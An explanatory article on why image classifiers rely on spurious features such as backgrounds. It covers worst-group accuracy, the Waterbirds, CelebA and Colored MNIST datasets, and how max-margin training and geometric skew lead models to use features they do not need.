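# Why classifiers fail under spurious correlations: the mechanisms and what they mean for a common remedy

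## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on a spurious correlation?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs match the labels on a collection of examples. The model can learn any pattern that helps it match those labels, including patterns that hold only in the training data. A classifier relies on a spurious correlation when its output depends on a feature that is correlated with the label in training but may not be where people later use the model.

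*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents the standard example as a thought experiment. A neural network is trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. It then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel".

The example is invented, but it resembles a real test with cows, though not camels, in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave photographs of cows to an online image-recognition service. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow". The paper's main evidence comes from camera traps, which stay in one place and so photograph animals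 against a nearly constant background. A classifier trained on images from ten locations made errors on 19.06% of new images from those locations and 41.04% of images from locations it had never seen. Cropping each image to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. These figures show that accuracy at familiar locations is a poor guide to accuracy at new ones, but they don't isolate the effect of the background, because a cropped image keeps its lighting, its viewpoint and some scenery.

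### Training, testing and groups

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, ERM picks the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

This formula doesn't depend on why a feature goes with a label. If most cows in the training data stand on grass, a classifier can lower its average loss by using the grass. A test set from the same source won't reveal this, since most of its cows stand on grass too. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves a trade-off which implies that relying on spurious correlations can even improve performance on data from the training distribution. Detecting the problem requires an out-of-distribution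 (OOD) test, which uses data from a different distribution. In an extreme version, every cow stands on sand and every camel stands on grass.

It helps to split the training data by whether the spurious feature agrees with the label. Nagarajan's talk slides show a training set with 45 cows on grass, 45 camels on sand, 5 cows on sand and 5 camels on grass. The 90 animals in their usual surroundings form the majority group, and the other 10 form the minority group. A rule that uses only the background gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong. Its average accuracy is 90%, which hides the failure on the minority group. Worst-group accuracy exposes that failure because it is the lowest accuracy across all combinations of label and spurious feature. The background rule's worst-group accuracy is 0%, while a rule that uses only the animal's shape would score 100% on both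 measures.

### Spurious relative to what?

Calling the background "spurious" sounds like a remark about backgrounds. It is really a remark about the range of conditions under which somebody wants the classifier to work. Each such condition is an environment (some papers say "domain"): a country, a hospital, a camera location. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, start from a set $\mathbb{D}$ of environments and define the best classifier as the one whose worst error rate over the set is lowest:

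$$h^* = \arg\min_h \max_{D \in \mathbb{D}} L_D(h)$$

Here $L_D(h)$ is the error rate of classifier $h$ in environment $D$. The features that $h^*$ uses are the core features, which they call "invariant", and the features it ignores are spurious. Someone has to choose $\mathbb{D}$, and a feature that is core under one choice can be spurious under another.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a regression example, where the task is to predict a number $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. The variable $X_1$ is random with variance $\sigma^2$, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Least squares puts a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. These weights are about 0.09 and 0.91 for $\sigma^2 = 10$, and about 0.05 and 0.95 for $\sigma^2 = 20$.

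Whether $X_2$ is a good feature depends on which environments the predictor must handle, even though the training data can be the same in each case. If environments differ only in $\sigma^2$, which never exceeds 20, then the error of any fixed predictor is largest at $\sigma^2 = 20$. The predictor with the smallest worst-case error puts about 0.95 of its weight on $X_2$, which is a good feature for that set of environments. If environments can also set $X_2$ to any value, such as a million, then any weight on $X_2$ exposes the predictor to unlimited error, and the smallest worst-case error comes from predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone.

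Worst-group accuracy applies the same idea, with every possible mixture of the groups as the set of environments. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, point out that the worst mixture always consists of a single group, since an average can't be worse than its worst component. The measure therefore depends on how the groups are chosen. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority groups, one earlier training method that had done well on the original data lost about 34.7% of its performance.

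In an older definition from statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal but comes from chance or a third variable. This definition often agrees with the worst-case one, as in the regression example, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. The two differ when a non-causal relation is stable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and night-time brightness, which don't cause each other but both depend on the phase of the moon. A model could still predict tides reasonably well from brightness, and over any set of environments in which moonlight dominates, the correlation would not be spurious under the worst-case definition. If the set also included a city with street lamps, it may become spurious. Bell and Wang also found, in a first sample of 65 papers on the subject, that very few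 used a formal causal definition. Researchers mostly judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, generalised to new data, resembled what a human would use, or did harm.

In a third usage, researchers speak of "shortcuts", which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. A shortcut in this sense is a rule that some model has learned, whereas a feature can be spurious without any model using it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) argues that the field still has no unified formal definition, and proposes one that compares two features by a given model's errors on examples where the features conflict. Under this definition, the background is not a shortcut if the model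 uses only the core feature, though it is still spurious in the worst-case sense.

A well-known medical case shows how the three definitions can disagree. Bell and Wang describe a study of pneumonia detection across three hospitals in which the network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token's position differed between hospitals, so it indicated how common the disease was at each. The token doesn't cause pneumonia, so it is spurious on the causal definition whichever hospitals are considered. On the worst-case definition, it can be useful as long as the set contains only those three hospitals, with the same practices and the same patients. The rule counts as a shortcut once it fails at a fourth hospital.

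### Linear classifiers, margins and losses

Much of the theory concerns linear classifiers, which are simple enough to work out by hand. Code cows as $y = +1$ and camels as $y = -1$. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts the class by the sign of the total:

$$h(x) = w_{\text{core}}\,x_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{sp}}\,x_{\text{sp}} + b$$

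The weight norm is the length of the weight vector, here $\sqrt{w_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{sp}}^2}$. The margin of an example is $y \cdot h(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right and then grows with the example's distance from the decision boundary. Doubling the weights and the constant doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so the size of a margin means little until the scale is fixed. The max-margin classifier fixes the scale by requiring a margin of at least 1 on every training example, and it is the linear classifier with the smallest weight norm that meets this requirement.

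In the simplest case, shape is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and $b = 0$. With weights of 1 on shape and 0.5 on background, majority examples have a margin of 1.5 and minority examples a margin of 0.5. Every prediction is correct, but the minority margin is below the required 1. With weights of 1 on shape and 0 on background, all examples have a margin of 1, and no shorter weight vector gives every example a margin of at least 1. The max-margin classifier therefore ignores the background on these data.

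Training usually minimizes a loss that shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, such as the exponential loss $e^{-m}$ or the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. At the margins above, 1.5 and 0.5, the exponential loss is 0.22 and 0.61, and the logistic loss is 0.20 and 0.47. Neither loss reaches zero at any finite margin. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. When a linear classifier can separate the data, the weight vector grows without bound, and under some conditions its direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier.

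### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two image datasets turn up in most experiments on the subject. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl carry the label "waterbird" and all other species "landbird"; the scenes are oceans and lakes, or bamboo and broadleaf forests. In training, 95% of the birds of each class appear on the matching background. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is whether the hair is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the group sizes:

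| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

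Waterbirds fits the cow and camel pattern well, with 240 minority images and 4,555 majority ones. CelebA fits it badly. Men with blond hair are rare, but most of the women aren't blond either, so if "woman" is supposed to go with "blond", the largest group in the dataset, non-blond women, goes against the correlation. For CelebA, "smallest group" is therefore a safer term than "minority group".

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on both datasets with ERM until it fitted the training images almost perfectly, including those of the smallest groups. On Waterbirds, its average test accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, it averaged 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, lower than random guessing would achieve. The Waterbirds test set places birds evenly on land and water, so the reported average weights each group by its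 share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

The 41.1% is uncertain by several points from chance alone, since it matches 74 right answers out of only 180 blond men in the test set. Part of the failure may also come from the rarity of the blond class as a whole, which makes up only about 15% of the training faces. Waterbirds has some wrong labels, and the 2025 paper on ambiguity sets also reports results on a corrected version. Later training methods have beaten the ERM result by a wide margin, so it is best read as a historical baseline. Plain ERM still shows the gap, though. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) reran it in *SAGE* and got average and worst-group accuracies of 90.8% and 73.2% on Waterbirds, and 95.5% and 44.6% on CelebA.

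This behaviour is odd on Waterbirds, because the species alone determines the label and the bird is in every picture, whatever the background. Why does a model use the background when the bird's shape would be enough?

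## Why is it not enough to say that the spurious feature is informative?

The fact that the background is informative doesn't explain why classifiers use it on Waterbirds, where the species leaves no doubt about the label. It does explain why they use it when the core feature is noisy. If an animal's shape sometimes leaves its species in doubt, a classifier that also uses the background will be right more often on the training distribution. Several early theoretical papers rely on this explanation, and it is correct for the cases they describe.

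### Two noisy features

Suppose that cows ($y = +1$) and camels ($y = -1$) are equally common, and that each of two features equals the label plus independent Gaussian noise. The noise has variance $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$ in the core feature and $\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2$ in the spurious one. The Bayes-optimal classifier is the rule with the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach on a given distribution. It predicts whichever label is more probable given the features, so its form follows from the odds. A single feature $x$ with variance $\sigma^2$ contributes

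$$\ln\frac{p(x \mid y=+1)}{p(x \mid y=-1)} = \frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2x}{\sigma^2}$$

Because the two noises are independent, the contributions add up, and the best rule predicts "cow" when

$$\frac{x_{\text{core}}}{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2} + \frac{x_{\text{sp}}}{\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2} > 0$$

The most accurate classifier on the training distribution gives each feature a weight of one over its variance, so it uses the spurious feature too if the core feature has any noise.

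Nagarajan and colleagues give this example in an appendix, but their formula divides each feature by its standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of its variance, which appears to be a mistake. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse the same model with more dimensions and get weights of $2\mu/\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ is the feature's mean for the positive class. In a numerical check with standard deviations of 2 and 1, dividing by the variance gives an accuracy of 86.8% and dividing by the standard deviation gives 85.6%, so dividing by the standard deviation can't be optimal. The argument still holds, because in both versions the relative weight of the spurious feature goes to zero as the core noise does.

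With $\sigma_{\text{sp}}$ fixed at 1, the correct formula gives these accuracies:

| Core noise $\sigma_{\text{core}}$ | Spurious weight ÷ core weight | Both features, training distribution | Both features, correlation reversed | Core feature only, either distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 86.8% | 25.1% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 97.7% |
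| 0.25 | 0.06 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, the spurious feature adds almost 18 percentage points to training accuracy, and the classifier does much worse than chance once the correlation reverses. With a core noise of 0.5, the spurious feature adds only 1 point in training and lowers accuracy by nearly 7 points after the reversal. With a core noise of 0.25, it has little effect in training or after the reversal.

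Collecting more data from the same distribution wouldn't help in the first three rows. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume infinitely many examples from each training environment, and the Bayes-optimal classifier still uses the unstable features. The training algorithm works correctly in this case. It finds the best classifier for the training distribution, but the user wants one that also works on other distributions.

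### Colored MNIST

The best-known dataset of this kind is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built to test their training method, invariant risk minimisation. MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 a preliminary label of 0 and the digits 5 to 9 a preliminary label of 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. They coloured images red for a final label of 1 and green for 0, then swapped each image's colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

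A classifier that identifies every digit correctly can match only 75% of the final labels. Colour matches 80% of them in the first training environment and 90% in the second, or 85% on average, but only 10% at test time.

Using both features is no more accurate than using colour alone. Shape and colour point to different labels in 32.5% of the training images, made up of 21.25% where colour is right ($0.85 \times 0.25$) and 11.25% where shape is right ($0.15 \times 0.75$). The most accurate rule therefore always follows colour. Shape affects only how confident the classifier should be, which is 94% when the two features agree and 65% when they don't.

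The trained networks behaved much as this calculation suggests. Over ten runs, ERM averaged 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. The training figure is above 85%, the highest accuracy that any rule could be expected to reach on new images from the same environments, so the networks had probably fitted the noise in some individual images. The test figure is above the 10% expected from colour alone, so the networks probably also used shape to some extent. Networks given only greyscale versions of the images reached 73.5% in training and 73.0% in test, close to the 75% limit.

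If this explanation is right, colour should lose its advantage when the label noise falls below about 15%, since shape then matches more training labels than colour. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) varied the noise and found roughly this pattern. ERM learned colour when the noise was above 20% and shape when it was below 10%. In between, it did worse than two methods designed to find stable features, so the switch did not happen abruptly at 15%.

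Any classifier that ignores colour loses 10 percentage points of accuracy on the training distribution, so someone who will use a classifier only in the two training environments should let it use colour. Because the failure is built into the data, Colored MNIST is a reliable test of whether a method can give up an informative feature, but weak evidence about tasks with clean labels.

### When the core feature determines the label

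Whether the core feature is noisy depends partly on where the labels come from. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an imagined conversation in which two graduate students contrast two kinds of label. The result of a tumour biopsy doesn't come from the X-ray image, so the image may not determine it. When people label photographs by looking at them, the label is close to a fixed function of the image, and one student concludes that ERM has a great chance of succeeding. The other replies that ERM could still run into problems if there is too little data or the model is too small.

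The optimistic half of that exchange follows from the mathematics above. If the core feature determines the label, then anyone who knows the core feature learns nothing more from the spurious one:

$$P(y \mid x_{\text{core}}, x_{\text{sp}}) = P(y \mid x_{\text{core}})$$

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) argues that, for perception tasks in general, the Bayes-optimal predictor on the training distribution depends only on the core feature. Ordinary training can still produce a model that uses the spurious feature, and the paper shows this even for a linear model.

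Nagarajan and colleagues show the same thing with a task that splits the digits into the same two classes as Colored MNIST but has no label noise. They passed each image through a fixed random layer with enough outputs for a linear classifier to separate the two classes perfectly. To each image's outputs they appended one number, $+\mathcal{B}$ or $-\mathcal{B}$, to represent the background colour. In the test data, this number always disagreed with the label. As the share of training examples in which it agreed with the label rose from 50% to 100%, the max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily. They report similar results for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

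The core features already classified every training digit correctly, so the extra number couldn't have improved training accuracy. A defender of the noise explanation could object that the core features may still misclassify some future digits. They may, but the max-margin classifier depends only on the training examples.

A classifier with a perfect core feature doesn't need the spurious one, but it may still use it. Many different classifiers have 100% accuracy on such data. One is the earlier classifier with weights of 1 on shape and 0.5 on background, which can fail if the background goes beyond $\pm 1$ at test time. For example, a cow with a background of −3 gets a score of $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so the classifier labels it a camel. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) gives a similar two-dimensional example, in which the core feature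 is fully informative and ERM can still fail if the spurious feature can take new values. Since these classifiers are equally accurate on the training distribution, which one is learned depends on the training algorithm.

### Five conditions for an easy task

To find out what drives that choice, Nagarajan and colleagues define a class of tasks from which they have removed the more obvious causes of failure. They call a task easy to learn if it meets five conditions:

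1. The core features determine the label, so the best classifier $h^*$ has zero error in every environment. This rules out the noisy core features of Colored MNIST.
2. The core features have the same distribution in every environment. This rules out failures in which the test animals are simply harder to recognise, for instance because something hides part of each one.
3. Among examples with the same label, the spurious feature is independent of the core features. This rules out failures that exploit a link between the two, such as grass appearing mainly behind cows of one particular shape.
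4. The spurious feature is a single number that takes only two values in training, $-\mathcal{B}$ and $+\mathcal{B}$. This rules out failures in which many weak spurious features add up to a strong one, or in which a continuous feature has specially chosen values.
5. The classifier receives the core and spurious features as separate inputs. This rules out failures that arise because the two are mixed together and hard to pull apart.

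The first condition matters most here, and breaking any of the other four can itself cause a failure. Real data will rarely meet all five. Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that the mix of cow breeds differs between countries, which breaks the second condition. They argue that ERM fails more easily when a core feature is unstable, so a failure is more informative when the core features are stable. The conditions still allow a strong correlation between the spurious feature and the label, and any amount of variation in the core features within a class.

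### The four-point dataset

The simplest easy-to-learn task has one core feature, which equals the label ($x_{\text{core}} = y$). The spurious feature is $y\mathcal{B}$ with probability $p$ and $-y\mathcal{B}$ with probability $1-p$, where $0.5 \le p < 1$. Every training example is therefore at one of four points. The majority group consists of cows on grass, at $(1, \mathcal{B})$, and camels on sand, at $(-1, -\mathcal{B})$. Cows on sand are at $(1, -\mathcal{B})$, and camels on grass are at $(-1, \mathcal{B})$.

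For the max-margin classifier, the margin requirements at the four points are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cow on grass:}\quad & w_{\text{core}} + \mathcal{B}w_{\text{sp}} + b \ge 1\\
\text{camel on sand:}\quad & w_{\text{core}} + \mathcal{B}w_{\text{sp}} - b \ge 1\\
\text{cow on sand:}\quad & w_{\text{core}} - \mathcal{B}w_{\text{sp}} + b \ge 1\\
\text{camel on grass:}\quad & w_{\text{core}} - \mathcal{B}w_{\text{sp}} - b \ge 1
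\end{aligned}$$

Adding the four lines cancels the $w_{\text{sp}}$ and $b$ terms and leaves $4w_{\text{core}} \ge 4$, so the core weight must be at least 1. The weight norm is therefore at least 1, and it equals 1 only if $w_{\text{core}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{sp}} = 0$. These weights satisfy all four lines with $b = 0$, so they are the solution. The max-margin classifier ignores the background, as it did in the earlier example with $\mathcal{B} = 1$.

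The probability $p$ does not appear in this calculation. It affects how many copies of each point the training set contains, but the margin requirements are the same for one copy as for a thousand. A background that matches the label 99% of the time therefore gets no weight, as long as the training set includes at least one minority example. If the set contains one cow on sand, adding its margin requirement to the one for camels on sand gives $w_{\text{core}} \ge 1$, because the two animals differ only in the core feature.

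The result changes abruptly at $p = 1$, when there are no minority examples. The shortest weight vector then puts $1/(1+\mathcal{B}^2)$ on the core feature and $\mathcal{B}/(1+\mathcal{B}^2)$ on the spurious one. For $\mathcal{B} = 1$, both weights are one half, so a cow on sand gets a margin of zero.

For any $p$ below 1, neither the Bayes-optimal rule nor the max-margin classifier uses the background, however informative it is. (Gradient descent stopped after a finite time does keep some weight on it, but this is due to the training process, not the solution it is approaching.) Yet the max-margin classifier does rely on the spurious feature in the digit task with the added number, which meets the same five conditions. One difference is that all cows in the four-point data have the same core value, whereas handwritten digits vary a great deal, and some are much harder to separate than others.

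## Why does a maximum-margin classifier use a feature it does not need?

A large group of handwritten digits will usually include a few that lie close to the boundary between the classes, while a small group may include none. In that case, the minority group needs only small weights on the core features to reach a margin of 1, and the majority group can get much of its margin from the background. A classifier that combines these core and background weights can have a smaller weight norm than one that uses core features alone. Core features can fit the minority group with a much smaller norm than they need to fit the whole dataset, a gap that Nagarajan and colleagues call geometric skew.

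### A worked example with two features

Suppose the background is +2 for grass and −2 for sand, and the core feature is positive for cows and negative for camels. The absolute value of the core feature, the core distance, is larger for animals that are easier to recognise. For both species, the smallest core distance in the training set is 1 among majority animals and 4 among minority animals. The data are symmetric between cows and camels, so the constant $b$ is 0.

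With a positive core weight, every other animal has at least as large a margin as the nearest one in its group, so only two requirements matter:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{majority:}\quad & w_{\text{core}} + 2w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1\\
\text{minority:}\quad & 4w_{\text{core}} - 2w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1
\end{aligned}$$

A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 because the majority animals are at distance 1. A weight of 0.25 would be enough for the minority animals alone.

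A classifier that also uses the background can meet both constraints with a smaller norm. Adding the two lines gives $5w_{\text{core}} \ge 2$, so the core weight must be at least 0.4. At exactly 0.4, the majority line requires a spurious weight of at least 0.3 and the minority line allows at most 0.3. These weights have a norm of $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.5$, half the norm of the classifier that uses only the core feature. A larger core weight would allow a smaller spurious weight but increase the norm, so (0.4, 0.3) is the max-margin solution.

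This classifier classifies every training example correctly. But a new minority animal at core distance 1 has a margin of $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so the classifier mislabels it. A classifier that used only the core feature would have a margin of 1 on the same animal.

If the nearest minority animal in the training set also has a core distance of 1, the minority requirement becomes $w_{\text{core}} - 2w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1$. Adding this to the majority line gives $w_{\text{core}} \ge 1$, and the solution is (1, 0). The four-point data are an example, because every animal in them has a core distance of 1.

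The same calculation for other positions of the nearest minority animal gives:

| Core distance of nearest minority animal in training | Core weight | Spurious weight | Weight norm | Minority animals the classifier gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.69 | Core distance below 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Core distance below 1.5 |
| 9 or more | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Core distance below 4 |

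A positive spurious weight doesn't always cause errors. If no animal has a core distance below 1, the classifier in the second row makes no mistakes as long as the background stays at ±2. It would misclassify a minority animal at distance 1 if the background reached ±6 at test time, because the margin would then be $0.67 - 1 = -0.33$.

The nearest minority animal can be further away simply because the minority group is smaller, even though the conditions for an easy-to-learn task ensure that cows on sand look no different from cows on grass. Suppose that 1% of all animals have a core distance as small as 1. A majority group of 1,000 almost certainly includes at least one of them, but a minority group of 10 has only about a 10% chance of including one ($1 - 0.99^{10}$). At test time, a cow on sand is just as likely as a cow on grass to be this hard to recognise, and the classifier gets these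 hard cows on sand wrong.

### The general result

Real images have many core features, so the core weight becomes a vector. Let $\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}$ be the shortest vector of core weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and let $\mathbf{w}_{\min}$ be the shortest one that does so for the minority group. The ratio of their norms,

$$\kappa = \frac{\|\mathbf{w}_{\min}\|}{\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\|},$$

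is at most 1, since the minority group is part of the dataset. A small $\kappa$ means a large geometric skew. In the example, $\kappa = 0.25$.

Theorem 1 of Nagarajan and colleagues limits the spurious weight of the max-margin classifier from both sides. In its informal version, for any easy-to-learn task with $\mathcal{B} = 1$,

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa} - 1$$

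The lower bound comes from comparing two classifiers. The first uses $\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}$. The second puts a weight of $1/\mathcal{B}$ on the spurious feature, which adds 1 to every majority margin and subtracts 1 from every minority margin. It then uses core weights of $2\mathbf{w}_{\min}$ to bring the minority margins back up to 1. The full proof also requires that the core weights for the minority put no majority example on the wrong side. The second classifier has a norm of $\sqrt{4\|\mathbf{w}_{\min}\|^2 + 1/\mathcal{B}^2}$, which is 0.71 in the example, and the max-margin classifier's norm can't be larger. If the max-margin classifier had a small spurious weight, its core weights would have to supply nearly all of the majority's margin, so their norm would be nearly as large as that of $\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}$. The spurious weight must therefore be large when $\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}$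 has a much larger norm than the second classifier.

For the upper bound, a positive spurious weight lowers every minority margin by $\mathcal{B}w_{\text{sp}}$, so the core weights must give the minority a margin of $1 + \mathcal{B}w_{\text{sp}}$. This takes a norm of at least $(1 + \mathcal{B}w_{\text{sp}})\|\mathbf{w}_{\min}\|$, which can't exceed $\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\|$ because $\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}$ classifies everything without the spurious feature.

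As the minority group shrinks, $\kappa$ goes to 0 and the lower bound rises to 1. Switching an animal's background then lowers its margin by about 2, which turns a margin of 1 into about −1. As the minority group grows, $\kappa$ approaches 1 and the upper bound falls to 0, so the classifier ignores the background. In between, the bounds are loose, and at $\kappa = 0.25$ they allow any spurious weight from 0 to 3. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the result as a guide to the effect of the skew, not a tight numerical estimate.

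The informal lower bound also leaves out a term. The proof in the appendix arrives at

$$\mathcal{B}w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa^2 + \frac{1}{4\mathcal{B}^2\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\|^2}}$$

The extra term matters when small weights on the core features are enough to separate the data. If $\mathcal{B} = 1$, $\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\| = 0.1$ and $\|\mathbf{w}_{\min}\| = 0.001$, the informal bound requires a spurious weight of at least 0.8, which is impossible because the whole weight vector has a norm of at most 0.1. When the extra term is small, the bound in the proof is stronger than the informal one because it squares $\kappa$. In the worked example, the proof's bound on $\mathcal{B}w_{\text{sp}}$ is at least 0.29. The full theorem also gives an upper bound of 2, and the true value is 0.6.

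### Do real images have this geometry?

The theorem has practical importance only if $\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}$ is much longer than $\mathbf{w}_{\min}$ on real data. Each new training example adds a margin requirement, which can lengthen the shortest solution or leave it unchanged, but can't shorten it. In the four-point data, the norm stays at 1 no matter how many examples there are.

Nagarajan and colleagues used the digit task with the added number. They turned each image into 50,000 random features and fitted max-margin classifiers to training sets of up to 6,400 digits. The norm of the classifier that used only these core features grew with the number of digits. They set the spurious number to ±100, about a tenth of the length of the core feature vector. The resulting fall in accuracy doesn't come from stopping gradient descent too early, because they used the max-margin classifier itself.

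Their CIFAR-10 version used only two of the ten classes. When they sorted all ten classes into two groups of five, the random features gave poor accuracy even on ordinary test images. The norm grew with the size of the training set here too.

In a footnote, Nagarajan and colleagues take this observed growth as given and suggest, as a possible reason, that larger datasets contain rarer and harder examples.

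Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, offer a partial explanation using extreme value theory, the branch of probability that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. The largest of 100 draws from a Gaussian distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10,000 is 3.9 above it. A group of 10,000 therefore extends much further towards the boundary than a group of 100. For a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, the averages are 0.98 and almost exactly 1, so the two groups extend nearly the same distance. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that unequal group sizes tilt the max-margin classifier in the Gaussian case but not in the uniform one.

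Strictly speaking, an easy-to-learn task can't have a Gaussian core feature, because the tail would put a few cows on the camels' side. But examples can still become gradually rarer towards the boundary along the core feature, which has much the same effect in a finite sample. To explain the digit result this way, one would have to show that the digits' features are distributed like this.

If the core feature always lies at least a fixed distance from the boundary, the skew should fade as the dataset grows. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) includes a two-feature model in which this minimum distance is 0.1. As the training set grew, the distance of the nearest minority example settled at 0.1. By then the minority group contained examples about as hard as any in the majority group. The number of minority examples therefore matters as well as their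 share. When the minority share is 1%, a dataset with ten minority examples may have a large skew while one with a thousand has almost none.

### From linear classifiers to networks

Margins and norms are harder to define for neural networks, so Nagarajan and colleagues instead measured how far a network's weights moved from their starting values before the network fitted the training set. For a fully connected network on the digits, this distance grew with the size of the training set. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, it also kept growing when they used plain stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate (the size of each gradient step), but it levelled off when they used the Adam optimiser with a decaying learning rate. They attribute the levelling off to the shrinking steps. That explanation is plausible, but the mixed result makes the evidence for networks weaker than the evidence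 for linear classifiers.

They also tested a ResNet on a ten-class version of the cow and camel problem. They drew four lines on each CIFAR-10 image: a vertical line through the middle of each of the three colour channels, and a horizontal line through the first channel. Each line could be brighter or darker, which gives 16 possible patterns, and they assigned one to each class. In training, half of the images had the pattern of their own class, and the other half had the pattern of one of the other nine classes, chosen at random. Accuracy dropped by about 10 percentage points or more on test data in which the pattern no longer went with the class.

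Nagarajan and colleagues explain the drop by the same argument, since a ResNet's weights have to move further to fit more images. The experiment is consistent with this, but it doesn't isolate geometric skew as the cause. Half of the training images go against the correlation, so the "minority" is not small. The network also trained for a limited time, which can make it rely on a spurious feature even where the max-margin classifier does not. The random-features experiment avoids this problem, so it is better evidence for the geometric explanation.

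### Are large margins the wrong goal?

In the talk slides, Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination of the geometry of real data and the bias of training towards large margins. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, by Puli, Zhang, Wald and Ranganath, attributes it mainly to the bias. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classification, and with two classes it is the logistic loss. The paper proves that minimising this loss can lead to reliance on the spurious feature even when the core feature doesn't vary within a class.

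Puli and colleagues used data in which the core feature equals the label, as in the four-point dataset, the spurious feature is $\pm\mathcal{B}$, and the many other inputs are pure Gaussian noise. They trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples, with $\mathcal{B} = 10$. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. The model reached 100% accuracy in training and less than 40% in the test. It classified about 90% of test examples correctly when the spurious feature agreed with the label, but only about 30% when it disagreed.

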